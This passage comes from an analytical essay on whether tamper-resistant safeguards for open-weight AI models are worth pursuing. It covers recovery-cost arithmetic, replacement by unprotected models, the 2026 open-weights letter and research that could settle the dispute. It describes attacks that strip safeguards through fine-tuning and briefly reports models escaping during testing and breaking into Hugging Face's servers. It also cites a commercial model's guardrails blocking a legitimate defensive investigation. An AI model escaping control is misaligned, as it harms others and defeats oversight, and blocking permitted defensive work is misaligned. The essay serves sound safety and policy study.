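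However, MIRI's measure is in some ways more relevant to an attacker, because it includes models trained on the answers of stronger models, which Ho and colleagues tried to exclude. Someone rebuilding a capability would willingly use such answers.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a later newsletter article, gives a best guess of 10 times a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. Rerunning both sums with these figures, and including 1.4 times a year for hardware, gives:

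| Algorithmic progress per year | Cost today of a $10,000 barrier that lasts three years | Time for a $10 million rebuild to fall to $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | $27,000 | 20.5 years |
| 3× | $740,000 | 4.8 years |
| 6× | $5.9 million | 3.2 years |
| 10× | $27 million | 2.6 years |
| 20× | $220 million | 2.1 years |
| 60× | $5.9 billion | 1.6 years |

The middle column assumes, as the essay does, that the cost of breaking a safeguard falls as quickly as the cost of rebuilding. The last column shows that, even without that assumption, no safeguard on a $10 million model could maintain a $10,000 barrier for three years if algorithms improve tenfold or more each year. If they improve sixfold each year, the safeguard would have to make recovery nearly as expensive as rebuilding.

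The answer varies far too much to serve as a forecast. Across the range that Ho and colleagues give, from 1 to 50 times a year, the cost of a three-year barrier rises from $27,000 to $3.4 billion. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, lists three older estimates that agree with the essay's choice, at about 3 or 4 times a year. One of them covers the price of running models, not training them.

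The compute needed to train small models may also fall more slowly. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes most of the past decade's gains in pretraining efficiency to innovations that save a larger share of compute in larger training runs. The innovations that help equally at every size have together reduced compute by a factor of less than 10. An attacker rebuilding a small, specialized model might therefore benefit much less than these headline rates suggest. Nearly all the estimates come from language models, so nobody knows how well they apply to a model of DNA.

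The required cost depends less on the rate of progress when a safeguard has to last for a shorter time. For a safeguard to still cost $10,000 to break in one year, it must cost $14,000 to break today under hardware progress alone, $42,000 at the essay's combined rate, and $280,000 if algorithms improve 20-fold a year. A developer can plan around that range more easily, though current safeguards on small models cost less than even $14,000 to break.

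### What the calculation leaves out

The formula counts only the cost of computing. If the training material that a filtered model lacks costs $30,000 to collect, the model already passes the third level on the day of release, even if the computing costs only $50. But the price of data falls unevenly, not by a steady factor of 1.4 or 4.2 a year. It may stay at $30,000 for two years and then suddenly drop to zero.

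Making a biological weapon also takes equipment, materials and laboratory work, and the essay acknowledges that someone who can pay for all that may not care about another $10,000. If these expenses come to $90,000, a safeguard that adds $10,000 stops only people whose total budget is between $90,000 and $100,000, because anyone with less couldn't have finished anyway and anyone with more can pay for both. Hacking has few physical costs, so the same safeguard would matter to a larger share of attackers.

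The third level also assumes a skilled attacker, and skill is becoming easier to obtain too. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, from the AI policy research group GovAI, argues that language models now help people remove safeguards from biological models. If an agent can do the engineering, a beginner with $10,000 belongs at the third level.

The largest omission is probably replacement. The calculation follows one protected model for three years and doesn't ask when someone will publish an equally capable one without protection. The useful life of a safeguard is the shorter of two periods:

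effective durability = min(time until the safeguard falls within the attacker's budget, time until an unprotected equivalent appears)

*Open Questions On Open Weights*, a 2026 essay from the blog Astral Codex Ten, estimates that the best open-weight models are about six months behind the best closed ones and predicts that this gap will continue. If a developer published protected weights that matched the best closed model, an equally capable open-weight model without the protection might appear about six months later. Most open-weight models start further behind, so their unprotected equivalents would probably arrive sooner. A safeguard that could hold for three years would provide six months of protection or less, and most of the effort spent making it last longer would be wasted.

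Replacing a protected model with an unprotected one would take longer if every capable developer used a comparable safeguard, but that looks unlikely at present. Kim notes in *Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable* that Chinese companies still publish weights, while Meta has kept its most capable model closed. One developer can undo the restraint of all the others by publishing an unprotected model. The protection could still last longer for an unusual capability, such as designing DNA, because fewer groups build models that have it.

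Finally, every dollar figure depends on when the testers decide the capability has come back. They usually look for a target score on a multiple-choice test, but a model can reach that score without being able to guide someone through laboratory work, in which case the real recovery cost is higher than measured. The real cost could also be lower if an attacker needs only one fact that the test hardly covers. The essay acknowledges that a safeguard doesn't break at one clear moment, so the error in a recovery cost of $200 could be larger than the difference made by choosing 1.4 or 4.2.

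### What a short delay could be worth

If replacement limits a safeguard's protection to months, its value depends on what people can do in that time, because the danger doesn't fade the way sales of a Denuvo-protected game do.

Ryan Greenblatt's *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* (2025) gives a sense of the stakes. He estimates that once open-weight models can significantly help amateurs make biological weapons, releasing them would kill around 100,000 people a year in expectation, compared with a world in which only well-guarded closed models have that ability. "In expectation" means averaged over all possible outcomes: a 1% chance each year of an attack that kills 10 million people gives the same figure. A safeguard that removed half of this risk for six months would then save

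100,000 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 25,000 lives in expectation

Even if his estimate is ten times too high, that is 2,500 lives, which would justify a large expense. Greenblatt also thinks open release could reduce the larger risk that AI systems take control from people, by speeding up safety research and making the public more aware of AI.

The sum assumes that the safeguard prevents those attacks and doesn't just postpone them. Whether it does depends on outside defenses, such as vaccines, repaired software and checks on orders for synthetic DNA. *Thoughts on governing catastrophic AI misuse risk* argues that controls on DNA synthesis, specialized equipment and dangerous materials would work largely regardless of how robust model safeguards are. People are most exposed between the day attackers get the capability and the day these defenses are ready:

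period of exposure = date defenses are ready − date attackers get the capability

A six-month delay helps even if the defenses take longer than six months to build. If they will take five years and attackers would otherwise have the capability today, the delay shortens the exposure from five years to four and a half. The lag of open models behind closed ones could also help against AI systems that act on their own. *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues that if the closed models are aligned, meaning they reliably act as people intend, and the open ones are dangerous, the closed models will have six months to warn people and prepare.

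But the same essay contains the best argument that delay achieves little against human criminals. It claims that societies rarely prepare for a threat they can see coming but react strongly once it has done some damage, citing the September 11 attacks and COVID among other examples. If defenders start work only after the first attack, delaying that attack by six months also delays the defences by six months, and the period of exposure is still five years. A safeguard might even delay what would have been a small, instructive first attack until models are capable enough to make it a large one.

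The essay's author expects a mild attack to serve as a warning before a catastrophic one, because AI should make biological attacks twice as deadly before it makes them a thousand times as deadly, and most such attacks by non-state groups so far have killed nobody. The main weakness in this reasoning, which the author acknowledges, is that biological attacks are rare and AI improves quickly, so the period when an attempt would be a warning rather than a catastrophe may pass without one.

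The pessimistic argument is weaker for software, because companies already look for flaws and fix them without waiting for a disaster, and a delay lets them fix more. It is stronger for expensive public measures such as vaccine stockpiles, which a government must pay for in advance. A developer who wants to justify a safeguard by the delay it causes should therefore be able to name the defenses people are already building and estimate how much sooner those defenses will be ready than the attackers.

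## Whether to keep working on tamper resistance: the dispute in 2026

If a safeguard delays attackers by only a few months, people worried about dangerous models might do more good working on something else. Researchers disagreed about this in 2026, while a much larger group of companies argued about whether governments should restrict open-weight models. Few people in either debate want safeguard research to stop, but they disagree about which safeguards deserve the effort and how much developers or governments should rely on them.

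### One layer among several

Casper and colleagues make the broadest case for continuing. They list 16 unsolved technical problems in five areas: choosing training data, making models resist tampering, testing models after tampering, releasing them in stages, and tracing copies afterward. They consider each approach imperfect and expect a combination to work better.

They think nobody knows yet whether developers can build in enough tamper resistance to matter, since even an attack of several thousand steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. But they mention several ideas that researchers have hardly explored. A developer could run resistance training for much longer, start it during pretraining, or train against a wider range of attacks. Researchers could also study how models that never learned a subject work internally, and design training that imitates them. Training against a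 wider range of attacks might have stopped some of those that broke TAR, though attackers could still choose their method after the developer had finished training.

How much a second layer adds depends on whom it stops. Suppose a safeguard stops 30% of would-be attackers and checks on DNA orders stop 50%. If the two work independently, the share of attackers who get past both is

0.7 × 0.5 = 35%

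so adding the safeguard reduces the successful attackers from 50 in 100 to 35. But a safeguard mostly stops people with little skill or money, and the DNA checks may stop the same people. If they would have stopped all of them anyway, the safeguard adds nothing. Casper and colleagues don't estimate this overlap.

*Investing in Robust Safety Mechanisms is critical for reducing Systemic Risks*, a short position paper on an online forum, responds to the objection that improving refusals is futile because anyone with the weights can undo them. It argues that the work is worthwhile if it makes tampering harder. Its evidence is TAR and ReFAT, a method that spreads a model's refusal mechanism across many weights so that it is harder to remove. TAR did much worse in other researchers' tests than its designers had reported, so half of this evidence is now weak. The paper did call for such tests, and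 for measurements of how much harder each improvement makes an attack.

### Leaving the dangerous part out

Thinking Machines is more interested in separating dangerous capabilities from general ability. It hopes that filtering the pretraining data or training the model further afterward can reduce capabilities that depend on specialized knowledge, but it calls this an open research question.

One candidate is modular training, which puts dangerous knowledge in removable weights. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called it promising. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) report in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* that one model trained with their method, GRAM, can stand in for several models, each with a different category of dangerous knowledge filtered out. The work is preliminary, and Anthropic has not applied it to the models it sells. One reader of the announcement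 asked whether GRAM will remain useful once models can learn continually and work out the missing knowledge again, a question that also applies to filtering.

How easily harmful abilities can be separated from useful ones also depends on the subject. Casper and colleagues say it is still unclear whether filtering can limit harmful abilities that are closely tied to useful ones, as attacking computer systems is to defending them. A model that can't recognize a flaw in a program can't exploit it or repair it. Methods for making a pathogen more dangerous are probably easier to leave out without much harm to other uses.

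The essay that priced a $10,000 barrier favors a more selective approach. It gives low priority to any safeguard whose recovery cost doesn't grow faster than the model, unless the safeguard works in some way other than raising costs, and it favors concentrating on large models. Recovery cost can grow faster than the model only if larger models need more tokens to recover the capability. The essay suggests they may need fewer, because larger models learn more from each example.

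The condition seems slightly too strict. If the cost of an attack grows in proportion to model size, an attack that costs $200 on a 7-billion-weight model would cost $20,000 on a 700-billion-weight one. That is not far below the essay's $27,000 target for the case where only hardware improves, so a modestly better method could close the gap. If algorithms also improve quickly, the target is much higher and the author's skepticism is easier to defend.

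### Work outside the weights

Some people would start with the physical steps an attacker can't avoid, as *Thoughts on governing catastrophic AI misuse risk* does in its minimal strategy against biological misuse. Checks on DNA orders would keep working after someone strips a model's safeguards, but they don't prevent hacking, which requires only a computer.

Kim describes four kinds of action the US government could take if Chinese open-weight models could help people build biological weapons. Most would apply only if the government concluded that the risk was unacceptable. She would prefer safeguards to become robust enough that the government needs none of these actions.

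Rosati's group proved its limit on slowing down training, then recommended more research on secure hardware and on encryption that allows computation on encrypted data. Casper and colleagues think either technique could help only in niche applications. Tying a model to approved hardware requires special machines that smaller developers may be unable to afford. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer work on data without decrypting it, so a developer could publish an encrypted model and remain the only one able to prepare inputs for it. But existing systems can handle only tens of millions of weights, and Inkling has about 10,000 times as many.

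A developer can also publish most of a model and keep a few layers on its own server. Attackers have found it easy to reconstruct the hidden layers when there are only a few of them, at least in small models, and a language model has to contact the server for every token it generates. With all three techniques, the customer can't run the whole model without the developer, so Casper and colleagues treat them as possible stages on the way to an open release.

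Another reason Thinking Machines releases its models in stages is to give vetted defenders a head start. Defenders need capable models to build and test their defenses, but wider access also reaches more people who might misuse the models. As defenses improve, a model the company withholds today could become safe enough to publish.

This procedure is sensible, but the company decides what counts as enough evidence. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* criticizes the fact that release decisions rest solely with developers, who have no shared standards to follow.

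### False confidence and blocked defenders

One commenter on the forum paper worried that words like "promising" would leave policymakers too optimistic about safeguards that may not be ready in time. If robust safeguards prove impossible in practice, the commenter wrote, the best option might be to pause AI development. The authors agreed that they should have made the uncertainty more explicit. Casper and colleagues also worry that, without common tests, developers have a reason to add "superficial safeguards" that perform well only on the evaluation.

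A weak safeguard can even increase the total risk if it makes a developer more willing to publish. Suppose the developer would publish a certain model with 50% probability without a safeguard and 80% with one, and that the safeguard stops a fifth of attackers. Taking the harm from an unprotected release as 1, the expected harm is

without the safeguard: 0.5 × 1 = 0.50

with the safeguard: 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64

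If a safeguard raised the chance of a model's release from 50% to 80%, it would have to stop more than 37.5% of attackers to reduce the expected harm (1 − 0.5 ÷ 0.8). These numbers are invented, and no one seems to have measured how much safeguards influence release decisions. Researchers could test this by giving officials or company staff the same test results for a model, with and without a description of its safeguard, and asking whether they would approve its release.

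Another commenter questioned why open-weight AI agents would follow the developer's rules, since their owners can change them however they like and the agents can search the internet for whatever the developer filtered out of the training data. This is a good objection to relying on refusals but a weaker one to filtering, because it is easier for an agent to find a document than to understand it.

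Safeguards can also get in the way of honest users. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped during testing and broke into Hugging Face's servers. According to The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic backs open-weight AI models*, Hugging Face tried to investigate with a commercial model, but its guardrails blocked the work, and the company then turned to GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model. Formosa Deportiva's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta warn against premature restrictions of open-weight models* reports that Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face told CNBC that the first model was Anthropic's Fable 5 and that its guardrails couldn't detect that Hugging Face was defending itself. The law firm Mishcon de Reya adds in *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* that professionals rely on open models for authorized security testing and analyzing sensitive data.

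The guardrails in this case belonged to a closed model, so the incident isn't direct evidence about tamper resistance. A company can lift a restriction on a closed model for a customer it trusts. But if GLM 5.2 had been unable to learn about cyberattacks, it could not have helped Hugging Face either, and nobody could have made an exception.

### The open-weights letter and Anthropic's reply

The companies argued about regulation more than research. On 24 July 2026, while US officials were considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, a group of companies published Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter urging policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions". The letter had 25 signatories on the first day, according to Ergocun's *Major tech firms urge US to embrace open weight models* (2026), and 235 by 2 August, according to Willison's *Open letters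 about AI development* (2026). The list later reached about 270, including Google, Meta and OpenAI.

The signatories concede that developers can't control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They argue that closed models can also fail, in ways outsiders can't detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. They also argue that open weights let many researchers find flaws and develop safeguards. The letter doesn't discuss whether those safeguards would survive tampering. One signatory, EleutherAI, helped build the filtered *Deep Ignorance* models, so signing the letter doesn't imply opposition to work on tamper resistance.

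Anthropic was the only leading developer that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Amodei replied on 27 July, in Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models*, that the company had never advocated a ban. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He wants mandatory testing for cyber, biological and alignment risks before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He thinks the testing would have to be global and include China to be effective.

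He disputed the letter's claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology he expects attackers to benefit more, because a capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while building a defense would take years even in the best case. The signatories were somewhat more cautious than his summary suggests, writing that openness "may be" an important path to safety.

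Both sides are partly right about safeguards. Researchers needed open weights to test TAR, RepNoise and similar defenses, so openness makes safeguards easier to study. But they mostly learned how to break these defenses, and attackers can read the same papers. Both sides also have money at stake. Nvidia, whose chief executive promoted the letter, sells chips to people who run open models, and Anthropic sells access to closed ones.

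### Measurements that could change minds

Several of these disagreements are about facts, and better measurements could narrow them.

The essay's author and people who are more hopeful about filtering both need to know how many tokens it takes to recover a capability in much larger language models. Finding out would require training filtered and unfiltered models of the same design at several sizes and running the strongest known attacks on each. Based on the estimated cost of the *Deep Ignorance* model, a pair with 70 billion weights would cost about $1.8 million with the same amount of training data, or $18 million with ten times as much. If larger models needed no more tokens, the essay's author would have reason to give up on filtering as a way to make attacks more expensive. If the number of tokens clearly rose with model size, that would be a reason to invest in filtering.

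Researchers could measure how fast attacks on a given set of published weights get cheaper by recording the cheapest successful attack each year. Estimates of algorithmic progress don't measure this directly. An attack that costs $50 now would cost $18 in three years if only hardware improved, and 67 cents if costs fell by a factor of 4.2 a year. The yearly records would also show sudden drops when someone published a new method or dataset.

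**Search.** Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of how much missing knowledge matters once a large model can look things up. Experts search the web in their own field better than non-experts do, so a model that already knows a subject may also search it better. A test would give filtered and unfiltered versions of one model the same tools and long, realistic tasks on a harmless subject, such as the medicine that Rathi and Radford filtered out. If the filtered model did nearly as well, the forum commenter would be right about filtering too.

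**Attack and defense.** Amodei wants testing before release to settle whether models help attackers or defenders more. Such tests can show what a model can do, but the balance also depends on how quickly hospitals and companies install security fixes. For software, researchers could compare how soon after a model's release the first attacks using it appear with how long it takes to fix most affected machines. For biology, they could compare how much a model speeds up novices' laboratory work, tested on harmless organisms, with how long a vaccine takes.

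**Adoption.** The essay's author doubts that anything would make developers around the world adopt even an excellent safeguard, and a single holdout could undo the effort. Casper and colleagues also think private developers have little incentive to develop robust ones. They checked the technical reports of the ten most-downloaded open-weight language models released between January and October 2025, taking one from each developer:

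| Safety measure | Reports that mention it |
|---|---|
| Choosing training data for safety | 6 of 10 |
| Training to resist tampering | 0 of 10 |
| Tests of tampered versions | 1 of 10 |
| Release in stages | 0 of 10 |
| Tracing copies | 0 of 10 |

A developer may use a method without mentioning it, and some of the six were describing data for later training, not pretraining. The count is also out of date, since Thinking Machines has now tested a tampered version of Inkling. Repeating the count every year would show whether practice is changing, especially if outsiders also attacked each new model to check the claims. The most useful thing to measure might be the time between the release of a protected model and the release of the first equally capable one without protection. If that grew from months to years, the doubts about adoption would be much weaker.

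### What measurement would not settle

Suppose everyone agreed that publishing a certain model would raise the yearly chance of a major biological attack from 1% to 1.1% and save small businesses $5 billion a year. They could still disagree about whether to publish it, because they might differ on how much a small increase in the chance of catastrophe should count against a large, fairly certain benefit.

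The letter's signatories and Amodei also fear different concentrations of power. The signatories don't want a few AI companies to control the technology. Amodei mainly worries that authoritarian governments will have more powerful models than the United States, and he thinks whether those models have open weights is irrelevant to that danger. Casper and colleagues say that some models might enable serious misuse if developers publish them, even with safeguards, and that others might concentrate a great deal of power if kept closed.

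The signatories want customers to own the models they use and adapt them to their own needs, but tamper resistance that works prevents owners from making certain changes. Most people would accept that restriction for nerve agents. They would probably disagree about whether to restrict changes involving security tools, medical advice or political speech, and a developer that learned to block changes on one subject could use the same method on the others.
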